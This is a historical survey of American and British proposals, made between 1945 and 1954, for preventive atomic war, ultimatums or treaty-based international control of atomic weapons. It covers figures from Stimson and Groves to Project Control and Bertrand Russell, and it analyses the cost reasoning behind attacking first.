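# Proposals for preventive war and imposed atomic control, 1945–1954

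## The American atomic monopoly and the choices it opened

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Few American policymakers expected that to last, and some of them, along with a number of scientists and philosophers outside government, thought the country should use its advantage decisively before the Soviet Union caught up. A few wanted to attack the Soviet Union. Others wanted to threaten an attack unless it put its atomic work under an international body. The American government offered a treaty instead, and when the talks failed, it settled into a long armed rivalry. Presidents Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower both rejected preventive war, though some people continued to argue for it for several years after the monopoly ended.

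### The bomb and the expectation of rivals

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. It dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later, killing tens of thousands of people in each city. In *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima*, Truman (1945) said the Hiroshima bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT; the true figure was probably nearer 13,500. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

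Britain had joined the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, as a junior partner in 1943. The two governments kept the programme secret from the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany. After a session of the Potsdam Conference on 24 July 1945, Truman mentioned to Joseph Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin had long known about the programme from his spies.

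In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, written three months before the first test, Secretary of War Henry Stimson (1945) warned Truman that although no other nation could build the bomb for some years, it was "practically certain" that the American monopoly could not last indefinitely. Scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process, and he expected them to find cheaper methods. He feared that a small nation might one day build the bomb in secret and conquer a much larger one within days.

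Estimates of how long the American lead would last were close to guesswork. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, thought the Soviet Union would catch up in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought it would take twenty. Hardly anyone expected the lead to be permanent. In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared publicly that no single nation could in fact have a monopoly of the weapon (Truman Library, 1945).

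### The first proposals

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the problem before the bomb was built. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the project. In 1944 he urged both Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt, in person, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on international control. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, people in the 1940s used this term to mean effective international regulation of atomic weapons and of the science and technology behind them. It could take the form of a treaty among many states or an international body with power over mines, plants and bombs.

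Bohr left open how control would work, including who would inspect and in what order states would give things up, but he was clearer about why an agreement was urgent. In a July 1944 passage later published in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he wrote that without one, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace" to human security. Churchill and Roosevelt turned him down. Churchill hoped that an Anglo-American monopoly would first win the war and then secure the peace. In September 1944 the two leaders privately agreed to reject any international agreement on "tube alloys", their code name for the bomb project. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) also provided for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

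That same month Bush and Conant gave Stimson a plan of their own. All countries would exchange scientific information freely, and an international organisation would have access to every atomic laboratory, plant and military site in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent it on to Roosevelt.

Other officials wanted to keep the lead. Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that if the United States stayed ahead, its future would be much safer and world peace much more likely. James Byrnes, soon to become Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead alone as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with.

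At Potsdam in July 1945, Stimson advised Truman to share nothing yet and to explore how the American head start might help change the character of the Soviet state. By 11 September he had dropped the idea because he thought demanding internal change would cause so much resentment that it would defeat its own purpose. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) proposed taking an offer directly to Moscow. The United States would stop work on the bomb and impound the ones it had, provided that Britain and the Soviet Union also stopped and all three promised never to use one without the others' consent. Stimson admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner, but he thought it riskier to keep negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". Robert Patterson, who was acting Secretary of War when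 the cabinet discussed the matter ten days later, backed him without reservation, and his *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* endorsed the direct approach to Moscow.

In November Bush gave Byrnes a more detailed scheme, the first to proceed by stages. States would begin by sharing basic science. A United Nations inspection system would follow, with a gradual exchange of more sensitive information. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Even Groves partly agreed. That month he and Bush wrote to Byrnes about a voluntary American step that would make atomic material unusable in bombs "without a period of preparation", which they thought might have a beneficial effect on the world.

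### The break between the allies

The Soviet Union was already racing to build an atomic bomb when Stimson warned Truman in September 1945 of a "secret armament race", as Stimson himself suspected. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had signed a decree that turned a small research effort into a crash programme, according to the Stanford historian David Holloway in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Stalin regarded the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union. Stimson's offer came too late to prevent the crash programme, but it might still have slowed or ended it.

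The bomb also failed to make Soviet diplomats more obliging. The Americans hoped it would when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London in September 1945, but Stalin feared that looking weak would invite more pressure, so he took a line that he called "tenacity and steadfastness". According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Byrnes adopted a cooperative approach once he realised that the monopoly was gaining him nothing in negotiations, and in December he took a modified version of Bush's plan to Moscow.

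The Soviets agreed there, to Byrnes's surprise, that the United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy. Their one condition was that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security. Each of the Council's five permanent members (at that time the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can block its decisions with a veto. Most members of the General Assembly, which decided by majority, stood closer to Washington than to Moscow, but in the Council the Soviet Union could stop anything it disliked. The condition was therefore far more than procedural, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out. It also meant that a permanent member caught breaking an atomic agreement could veto its own punishment.

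The UN General Assembly founded the Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. According to the Assembly's record, forty-seven of the fifty-one members voted for it and none against. The Commission consisted of the states on the Security Council, plus Canada. The resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, called for proposals on exchanging basic science, restricting atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and using inspection to protect states that complied against those that did not. The Commission was to work in stages, so that success in each would build confidence for the next.

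In June 1946 the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority over dangerous atomic activities, with punishments that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first, arranging controls afterwards, and keeping the veto. At the end of December ten members of the Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had failed by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. Neither country paused its atomic programme during the negotiations.

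Relations outside the Commission were also getting worse over the same months. Within a few weeks in early 1946, a Soviet spy ring was exposed, Moscow missed a deadline in Iran and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. In 1948 the Soviet Union cut the ground routes into Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe. These particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, but Truman meant them to signal that the United States would use such bombs to defend Western Europe if necessary. In April 1949 the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty, which committed it to that defence. Truman made no explicit nuclear threat in these years. Holloway judges that the monopoly made the Soviet leaders more cautious and also less willing to compromise.

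### The end of the monopoly and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2009) documents the test's detection. Truman announced the test to the public on 23 September, saying that other nations' development of the weapon "was to be expected" (Truman Library, 1949). But it came some years before the CIA had thought a test probable.

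American atomic superiority continued after the monopoly ended. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until the end of December. This superiority is partly why calls for a first strike continued into the 1950s, and they grew louder because of the Korean War, which began in June 1950.

The Soviet test also revived American work on the hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, in which an atomic explosion sets off a much larger one in a second fuel. Truman announced the programme in January 1950. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device with the force of ten million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953. In the spring of 1954 an American test reached fifteen million tons, more than a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviets successfully tested a hydrogen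 bomb of the full design in November 1955.

In March 1954 Churchill, prime minister again, wrote to Eisenhower that he had heard four or five of the new bombs would obliterate several million people in London. Three days later the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in a speech that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. An American attack in 1946 would have hit a country with no atomic weapons, but by 1954 anyone who recommended an attack had to take nuclear retaliation into account.

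### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

A state fights a preventive war when no attack on it is imminent but it thinks a later war is likely and expects to fight that war on worse terms. It makes a pre-emptive attack when it believes the enemy is about to strike. *Legal Distinction Between Preemption, Preventive and Anticipatory Self Defense* (Haynes, 2002) gives the American military's dictionary definitions. Pre-emption required "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent", while preventive war required only a belief that conflict, "while not imminent, is inevitable", and that delay would increase the risk.

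Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, although scholars dispute whether it qualifies. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a preventive war because the case for it rested on what Iraq might do later, though its defenders often called it pre-emptive.

A government that pre-empts can point to bombers on runways or troops at a border, though it may be wrong about what they mean, while one that starts a preventive war relies on a forecast, often years ahead, of what another government will want and be able to do. American officers of the late 1940s often mixed the two ideas. Some of the statements collected in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) recommend striking once the Soviets were preparing an attack, while others treat the building of a hostile force as reason enough. Only the second position is preventive war in the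 sense used here.

### A choice with a date

The American atomic monopoly would end abruptly with the first foreign test, which nearly everyone in the American government expected within a few years or a couple of decades. Whatever the United States chose to do with its monopoly, it could do on better terms before that test. An attack would meet no atomic reply, and a threat or an offer to give up the bombs would carry more weight because no other country had any. Waiting was also a choice, since it used up the time left to act on those terms. In September 1945, Stimson framed the question as how long the country could afford "to enjoy our momentary superiority".

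Expecting the monopoly to end did not settle what the United States should do, because a deadline was as much a reason to hurry towards war as towards a treaty. Bush and Conant expected a short monopoly and wanted to negotiate, while Groves expected a long one and was largely content to hold on to it. Threats could also bring the deadline forward. If Stimson was right that a display of the bomb would drive the Soviets to greater efforts, threatening them would shorten the time in which the threat was useful.

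Four answers came out of the debate:

- The United States should attack the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs, or at least before it had many.
- It should issue an ultimatum, threatening war unless Moscow accepted international control.
- It should offer a treaty that put dangerous atomic work under an international authority and punished any state that broke the rules.
- It should let the monopoly lapse and rely on containment, which meant resisting Soviet expansion over a long period without starting a war, and on deterrence, which meant preventing an attack by the threat of retaliation.

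The supporters of these four views overlapped. Those who wanted an ultimatum wanted much the same international control as those who wanted a treaty, and the punishments in Baruch's proposed treaty could extend to atomic attack. Truman's government offered the treaty while still building bombs, and it was already practising containment before the Commission finished its debates. Some officials supported international control out of conviction and others, as Zaidi and Dafoe found, out of caution or cynicism.

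Several people also changed their minds. Stimson did so in seven weeks and Byrnes in a few months. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell took longer, but his views changed more. In the later 1940s he favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international authority, according to *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*. After the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs, he looked to neutral countries to mediate between them, and by the mid-1960s he had decided that the United States was the main obstacle to world peace.

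## The case for attacking first

People who wanted to attack the Soviet Union argued that war was coming, that the American atomic advantage was shrinking, and that no defence would stop bombers carrying atomic bombs. They concluded that each year of delay would increase the eventual death toll. In the late 1940s, many Americans who opposed preventive war accepted much of this argument.

### The premises

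The claim about defence had the best support. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*, written in early 1946 by military planners who had consulted Groves, found no defence that would guarantee the safety of a vital target. The planners thought a fairly small number of bombs could kill millions of people. An enemy might not need aircraft, since agents could carry a bomb to its target in pieces and assemble it there. They expected surprise to become more valuable, which would make aggression more tempting, and thought dictatorships could exploit surprise most easily. They also thought the bomb would work best against a country with centralised industry, such as the United States.

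The planners also estimated the American lead. They expected that a great power starting from nothing could build a bomb in five to seven years with specialised equipment from abroad, and in fifteen to twenty without it.

The Joint Chiefs did not call for war, though these beliefs could easily have led them to. They wanted the United States to use its lead, while it had one, to set up international control. They doubted that any inspection system could be fully effective, expected the veto to block punishment of violators, and thought the final solution was a world state, which seemed out of reach. But they wanted to keep trying because they expected an atomic arms race if control failed.

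Supporters of an attack also treated war as certain. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, summarizes their reasoning as a choice between "a war that one wins now, or a war that one loses later". The study adds that this reasoning can persuade responsible leaders, because they pay attention to worst-case estimates, and in the worst case the enemy always attacks eventually.

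The failure to stop Hitler early made the argument hard to dismiss. Britain and France could probably have stopped him with modest losses in the mid-1930s, but they waited. According to the Office of Net Assessment, Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill and others thought that Stalin's Soviet Union should face the preventive war that Hitler's Germany had escaped. This reasoning assumes that Stalin resembled Hitler. George Kennan, one of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, thought Stalin was much less of an adventurer. If Kennan was right, the lesson of the 1930s did not apply.

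Americans also remembered Pearl Harbor. In January 1947 Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans, told the National War College that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat in a surprise attack.

In its strongest form, the argument was that attacking first would save lives, including Soviet lives. An attack in 1947 would kill a great many people, but it would use a small stock of crude bombs, whereas a war in 1957 might involve hundreds of much better ones on each side. To answer this argument, critics had to show that the later war was avoidable or that an attack in 1947 would not prevent it, not just that such an attack would be monstrous.

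### The monopoly years

In a memorandum of January 1946, within five months of Hiroshima, Groves considered how atomic weapons would change the army. He wrote that a realistic United States would not let any foreign power make or own them unless it was a firm ally that Americans trusted completely. If any other country started to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat.

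Groves could leave the date of an attack open because he expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb. But his condition for attacking was the start of manufacture of atomic weapons, and Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so the condition had arguably been met before Groves wrote it down.

James Burnham, a philosophy professor in New York and a former Trotskyist, had a much larger scheme. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), he claimed that the Third World War had begun in April 1944, when Greek sailors serving with the Allies mutinied in Egypt. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for world empire, and that atomic weapons made it too dangerous for them to remain rivals. He expected one of them to end up with decisive control, and he wanted it to be the United States.

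The book is a programme for American supremacy more than a plan for a surprise attack. But Burnham dates the start of the war to 1944. If he is right, an American attack could not start the war, so the usual objection to striking first would not apply.

Military officers also redefined "aggression". General Orvil Anderson was the main author of a 1947 report on the air campaign against Japan for the Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of what Allied bombing had achieved. As Gentile found, Anderson argued in its conclusion that a future enemy commits an overt act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". Destroying that force before the enemy could launch it was therefore "defensive action and not aggression". In an interview, he said more bluntly, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit."

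In December 1947 another group of experts wanted to write the idea into law. The Joint Chiefs had appointed a board to evaluate the 1946 American atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it, and Wedemeyer was a member. The board warned that atomic bombs, combined with biological and chemical weapons, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". Because an enemy with such weapons might strike by surprise, it wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". The board wrote that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense" and that the United States had to be ready to take them before a potential enemy could do serious damage.

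The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, so that Truman would consider them carefully. They agreed that he should think about changing the strategy, but left the decision to him because it was political. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, explained in a covering letter that under these paragraphs Congress would redefine aggression and "incipient attack", and the president would have a duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent or hinder an atomic attack. This retaliation could therefore come before the enemy had attacked.

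Some of this language would fit a pre-emptive attack on bombers about to take off, but a "potential enemy" need not be about to attack. Gentile reads the bracketed paragraphs of the Bikini report as a proposal for preventive war. That seems right to the extent that the board wanted permission to attack because of what an enemy could do. The Joint Chiefs had used equally broad terms in February 1947, in guidance on mobilising industry. They wrote that if warning time was too short for a build-up, the country had to recognise early that war was "practically at hand", because entering early would bring important military advantages.

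Anderson's definition also applied to the United States, which was building a force that could destroy the Soviet Union and choosing targets for it. If building such a force was an overt act of war, Moscow was entitled to attack the Americans in self-defence. Many American officers assumed that the Soviet Union would open any war with a surprise attack on American cities, which Gentile calls "reverse-preventive war". They took this as a reason to be ready to strike first, and a Soviet general who accepted Anderson's definition and feared an American surprise attack would have concluded the same.

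Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, another adviser on the Bikini tests, wrote more plainly than the board. In a classified memorandum to the Navy's General Board in April 1948, he strongly advocated a preventive war with heavy use of atomic weapons. Gentile reports that he had no problem with "knock[ing] hell out of Moscow with atomic bombs" and wanted to bomb other cities and industrial areas too. Ofstie also hinted at a surprise attack with bacteria, but only if there was evidence that the Soviets intended to use biological weapons themselves. But in October 1949, when the Navy was fighting the Air Force over money for bombers, he told a congressional committee that the strategic bombing of cities was morally wrong.

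Air Force officers made the case in their professional journal. In 1947 Dale Smith proposed one-way bomber missions over the Soviet Union and rewrote an old proverb as "the best defense is the first offense in force". A year later Colonel Matthew Deichelmann thought the public should be "enlightened" about atomic security so that the country's leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack.

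Gentile thinks the idea of preventive war became widespread among military planners, and that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of attacking first. Bernard Brodie, a well-known strategist of the period, remembered it as a live issue before 1950 among "a very small but earnest minority". The two accounts are largely compatible, since many officers wanted the option of striking first and wrote about it in conditional terms, but far fewer recommended starting a war outright.

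### After the Soviet test

Supporters of preventive war had wanted to exploit the American atomic monopoly, but they kept arguing for an attack after the Soviet test of August 1949 ended it. The United States was still far ahead, and they now aimed to destroy the Soviet atomic force while it was small.

The Soviet test also gave each side a new reason to fear the other. While only the United States had the bomb, no Soviet atomic strike was possible, and the case for attacking depended entirely on how the military balance was expected to change. Once both had it, each might gain by destroying the other's bombers on the ground. Preventive war became harder to tell apart from pre-emptive attack, because any American preparations for a preventive war would give Moscow grounds for a pre-emptive attack. The Korean War then made a general war seem much more imminent.

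In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the country should declare itself willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Americans would be the first "aggressors for peace". His proposal was broader than Anderson's, because he did not claim that a Soviet attack was coming, and a war to compel cooperation could start over almost any dispute. The State Department disowned the speech at once. Matthews kept his job for almost a year, until Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

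Anderson spoke out within days and fared worse. He had run the Air War College, the Air Force's school for senior officers, since 1947. He taught there that most of the bombers in an atomic attack would get through, so the only defence was to destroy the enemy's air power at its source. His teaching apparently caused him no trouble until he recommended preventive war to a newspaper. He said that he could break up the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to, and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, relieved him of his post, and he retired at the end of the year. Brodie wrote to him that the affair had put his view before the nation far more forcefully than anything else could have.

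In January 1951 Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force then in charge of planning for industrial mobilisation, made his case privately in a paper that the National Security Council numbered NSC 100. Chinese armies had by then driven the American-led forces back down the Korean peninsula. The paper recommended leaving Korea, attacking China by air and sea, and warning Moscow that further Soviet aggression in specified areas would bring atomic bombardment of the Soviet Union. Symington believed the United States was losing its atomic advantage without using it, and had perhaps two years left in which to do so. The atomic threat was conditional, but officials in Washington would have decided what counted as Soviet aggression, and Symington already believed Moscow was involved in the war in Korea.

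The most elaborate scheme of the period came from the Air War College. In *Project Control*, Dean (1984) traces it to a 1948 briefing where Air Force officers told State Department officials about their plans to destroy large Soviet cities. Kennan and his colleague Charles Bohlen objected strongly. Colonel Raymond Sleeper, who was in the audience, concluded that the Air Force was planning a war the country's political leaders could not use. He looked for a model in the Royal Air Force, which had controlled rebellious tribes in the Middle East in the 1920s and 1930s by bombing them or threatening to.

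Sleeper's project began in earnest in August 1953. More than a hundred officers studying at the Air University worked on it, with consultants from Harvard, Yale and other universities and advice from Anderson. They first asked whether the Western powers could have controlled Germany and Japan from the air before the Second World War, then applied the answers to the Soviet Union. In *War Gaming Project Control* (1954), a U.S. Air Force memorandum asking the CIA for help, Major General Richard Lindsay wrote that the aim was to control Russia so that "Soviet behavior would accord with the policies of the United States".

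The plan had three phases:

- Persuasion covered measures short of general war. The Air Force would patrol up to the edge of Soviet territory and fly reconnaissance missions over it, while the United States pressed for the unification of Germany and the end of the iron curtain.
- Pressure would follow if persuasion failed. Its main feature was an atomic offensive, mostly against military targets and above all the Soviet long-range air force. The planners wanted to increase the force gradually so that Moscow would negotiate early.
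- Administration was the running of the country afterwards, with a new Soviet government if necessary.

Sleeper's team thought their plan would work only while the United States kept its superiority in bombs and aircraft, which they assumed would last until at least 1957. Like the Bikini board, they wanted to redefine an aggressive act, in their case so that clear signs of Soviet preparations would call for a first strike. Their plan differed from Anderson's because it put the atomic offensive at the end of a sequence of demands. This makes it closer to the ultimatum proposals, though it was unusual among them in planning what to do if the Soviet Union refused.

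In 1954 Sleeper briefed the Secretary of Defense, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Arthur Radford. According to Dean, Radford thought the United States had the military means to carry out the plan and wanted the White House to see it, though he doubted that it was practical without the allies' unanimous agreement. The CIA agreed to help with the war games, but its officials noted privately that taking part did not mean they supported the conclusions. The Air Force then sent Sleeper back to a bomber unit, and the project faded without him.

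In the same year, an advanced study group under the Joint Chiefs raised the idea of deliberately bringing on a war in the near future, before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger, and proposed discussing it at the highest level of the government. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, was appalled. The Strategy Bridge's *The Army Looks to the Future* quotes his view that starting such a war would demonstrate "our complete and utter moral bankruptcy".

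The deadline for attacking moved from the first Soviet bomb to 1952 or 1953, then to the arrival of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, then to 1957 or later. Each time it passed, supporters of an attack could point to a larger danger ahead, and the danger was in fact growing. But the war they had called inevitable did not come, then or in the decades that followed. This counts against their near certainty, although the risk may still have been large and the world lucky.

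### Von Neumann's remark

The best-known remark in favour of preventive war is attributed to John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on the bomb during the Second World War, helped to found game theory and later advised the government on weapons. In 1950 he is supposed to have said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow ..." He reportedly added that if the other person suggested five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock.

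The evidence for this is thin. The remark appeared in *Life* magazine on 25 February 1957, in a profile by the journalist Clay Blair. Von Neumann had died on 8 February, so he could neither confirm nor correct it. Blair did not say who had heard it or where. Later authors have often repeated it, sometimes taking it from one another, which does not make it more reliable.

The remark fits with other things von Neumann believed. In a 1951 letter to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, he wrote that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably end in total war, and that the United States should therefore arm as fast as it could. The letter is good evidence that he expected war, but much weaker evidence that he wanted to start it. Blair described him as a supporter of preventive war, and he probably did talk that way, at least among friends, but nobody should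 rely on the exact words or treat them as a result of game theory.

Whoever made the joke, its logic is that if war is certain and the odds get worse every day, there is no reason to wait, even until later the same day.

### The cost of attacking and the cost of waiting

Supporters of an attack were comparing two expected losses, though they rarely wrote the comparison out. Call the loss from a war now L1 and the loss from a later war L2. Let p be the chance of the later war if the United States waits. Attacking may not remove that chance altogether, because the enemy could recover and fight again, so let r be the chance that remains. Attacking then costs fewer lives on average if

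L1 + r·L2 < p·L2.

Dividing by L2 and rearranging gives a simpler test: p must be greater than L1/L2 + r.

In an example with invented numbers, a war now kills 10 million people, a later one kills 100 million, and attacking now leaves a one in ten chance of the later war. The expected loss from attacking is 10 million plus a tenth of 100 million, or 20 million. The expected loss from waiting is 100 million times p, the chance of the later war without an attack. Attacking has the lower expected loss if p is more than 0.2.

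That threshold is low, which explains some of the argument's appeal. Someone who thinks war is nearly certain is comparing 20 million deaths from attacking first with almost 100 million expected deaths from waiting, and will find hesitation hard to understand. Someone who puts the chance at 15 per cent expects 15 million deaths from waiting, and so should wait. The two can disagree about attacking first solely because they disagree about how likely the later war is, even if they agree about how terrible it would be.

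Nobody could estimate p well enough to settle this. A 1 per cent yearly chance of war comes to about 18 per cent over twenty years, below the threshold for attacking. A 2 per cent yearly chance comes to about 33 per cent, well above it. No adviser in 1948 could have told these yearly risks apart, yet in this example the decision to kill 10 million people depends on the difference. The redefinitions of aggression removed the need to estimate p. If the enemy commits an act of war by building a force, or if the war began in 1944, then p is 1 by definition.

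The formula also helps explain how the argument survived the Soviet bomb. Retaliation raised L1. If a war now would kill 50 million people instead of 10 million, with the other invented numbers unchanged, p has to exceed 0.6. But hydrogen bombs would also raise L2, and if the later war would kill 300 million, the threshold falls back to about 0.27. A supporter could therefore accept that an attack would now be far deadlier and still argue that the danger of waiting had grown faster.

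Supporters usually left out r. They tended to write as if an attack would end the Soviet threat for good, which makes r zero. The table keeps the invented losses of 10 million and 100 million and changes only r.

| Chance of a later war after attacking (r) | Expected deaths from attacking | Attack only if p is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 20 million | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 40 million | 0.4 |
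| 0.6 | 70 million | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 million | 1 (never) |

The threshold for justifying an attack rises by the same amount as r, the chance of a later war despite the attack. If an attack does not reduce the chance of a later war, r equals p, the chance without an attack, and the attack only adds deaths, however few.

There were good reasons to think r was not close to zero. According to Dean, Kennan warned at the 1948 briefing that atomic attacks on Moscow, Leningrad and other cities would convince the Russians that Americans were barbarians trying to destroy their society, and would lead them to fight on indefinitely. Bohlen thought the psychological effects might endanger peace for a hundred years. Bombing could destroy reactors and laboratories, but survivors would know that a bomb could be built and would have a new reason to want one, as might other countries that saw the attack.

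The comparison also leaves open whose deaths count. A planner who counted only Americans could treat L1 as small in 1946, when the Soviet Union had no way to bomb American cities. But Russians killed by the bombs would make up much of the actual total, and Western Europeans killed in the path of the Soviet army would add to it. The comparison also treats waiting as a single decision, when in practice the United States could wait a year, learn more about Soviet intentions and decide again from a somewhat worse position. Finally, it weighs deaths that are nearly certain once the attack is ordered (L1) against deaths that depend on a forecast (p·L2).

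Burnham and Sleeper were unusual in addressing r. Burnham wanted American control of the world to last, so that no rival could rise again. Sleeper's team planned a separate phase for the aftermath and studied the Soviet army, bureaucracy, peasantry and national minorities for groups that might replace the Communists. Either plan might have reduced r, but it would have required supervising a bombed country of nearly 200 million people for as long as necessary, and L1 includes neither the money nor the further deaths involved.

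## The case for an ultimatum: Bertrand Russell and others

An ultimatum would have given the Soviet Union a way to avoid a preventive war. Its supporters accepted most of the reasoning for an attack, including the belief that a later war was likely and would be far worse. But they thought Stalin might accept international control if he expected atomic bombing for refusing and had no atomic bombs to retaliate with.

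Bertrand Russell is the best-known person to have argued for an ultimatum. He had helped to found modern logic, been imprisoned for opposing the First World War, and sat in the House of Lords as an earl. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) counted more than a dozen public statements by Russell about war with Russia between 1945 and 1948. Russell's position shifted over those years, mostly on whether Moscow would give in.

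### The argument

Russell did not oppose all wars. In 1943 he wrote that very few were worth fighting, and he had publicly supported the war against Hitler since 1940. *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz 2000) traces his belief in world government to 1915. He opposed the First World War, but he already expected lasting peace to come from a central authority that could force countries to obey it.

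Russell set out his argument in a 1947 pamphlet, *Towards World Government*, and thought it as inescapable as a mathematical proof. He argued that mankind could not survive long in an age of scientific warfare unless great wars stopped, and that only a single government with a monopoly of the most powerful weapons could stop them. The first step towards such a government was an international authority over atomic energy, which the United States had proposed and Russia was resisting. If many nations joined in diplomatic pressure, Russia might give way, and world government could then grow peacefully. If the pressure failed, he thought war was inevitable and would be less destructive if it came soon. Its main aim should be to create the world government.

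Blitz takes "diplomatic pressure" to mean a threat of war, which is hard to dispute given what Russell told audiences that year.

Russell had a good reason for dismissing treaties that merely banned the bomb. He told the Lords in 1945 that a country planning a war would lose more by obeying such a ban than by breaking it. He had a weaker reason for thinking that two armed blocs could not live side by side. In April 1947 he told the Lords that fear alone was keeping the peace, and that this fear would disappear once several nations had atomic bombs. He did not explain why governments would be less afraid when their own cities were in danger.

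Russell also drew on the experience of the 1930s. In "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War" (1946), he admitted that he had supported appeasing Hitler and said he had been wrong. He argued that concessions encouraged a government to keep demanding more, until it demanded something intolerable and the other side suddenly decided to fight. Russell thought Stalin had inherited Hitler's ambitions. He had disliked the Soviet government since visiting Russia in 1920, and the mistreatment of German civilians in 1945 convinced him that it was committing atrocities on the Nazi scale.

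### Russell's statements from 1945 to 1947

McMaster University's *Civilization and the Bomb, 1944–47* traces the outline of Russell's policy to his first article on the bomb, in August 1945. On 1 September he wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that only an American war on Russia within two years, leading to a world empire, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. He had not yet published his plan for an ultimatum.

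That plan appeared on 20 October 1945 in "Humanity's Last Chance", an article for the British magazine *Cavalcade*. Russell wanted a confederation of nations with overwhelming military power. It would invite the Soviet Union to join and give it time to think. If it still refused, he believed the confederation could justly go to war, provided that:

- peaceful persuasion had failed;
- the confederation could win without completely exhausting itself;
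- the world government was democratic;
- the purpose was a system in which wars would be less likely.

Russell added that a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find". This is the most damaging phrase in the article, because a government that has delivered an open ultimatum needs no pretext. Its reason for fighting is the other side's refusal.

Near the end of the article, Russell conceded that the scheme was utopian, since the United States would have to give up sovereignty too. As a second-best option, he suggested that the United States keep its monopoly for the time being and protect any country that allied with it and agreed not to make atomic bombs. Perkins points out that this anticipated the North Atlantic alliance by four years.

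Less than six weeks later, on 28 November, Russell gave the House of Lords a much milder version that contained no threat (Hansard 1945). He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Russians as soon as possible how to make the bomb, on condition that they cooperated, and to seek no national advantage in return. He thought scientists might persuade their Russian colleagues where politicians had failed. He also asked for tact, because the Russians felt, rightly in his view, that in any dispute they would be alone against everybody else. He did not expect another great war within ten years. He rejected the idea of giving the bombs to the United Nations because it was not strong enough to fight a great power.

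Five widely circulated American periodicals refused the 1946 article before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it that October, according to the editors' note in Russell (1946), *BR to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

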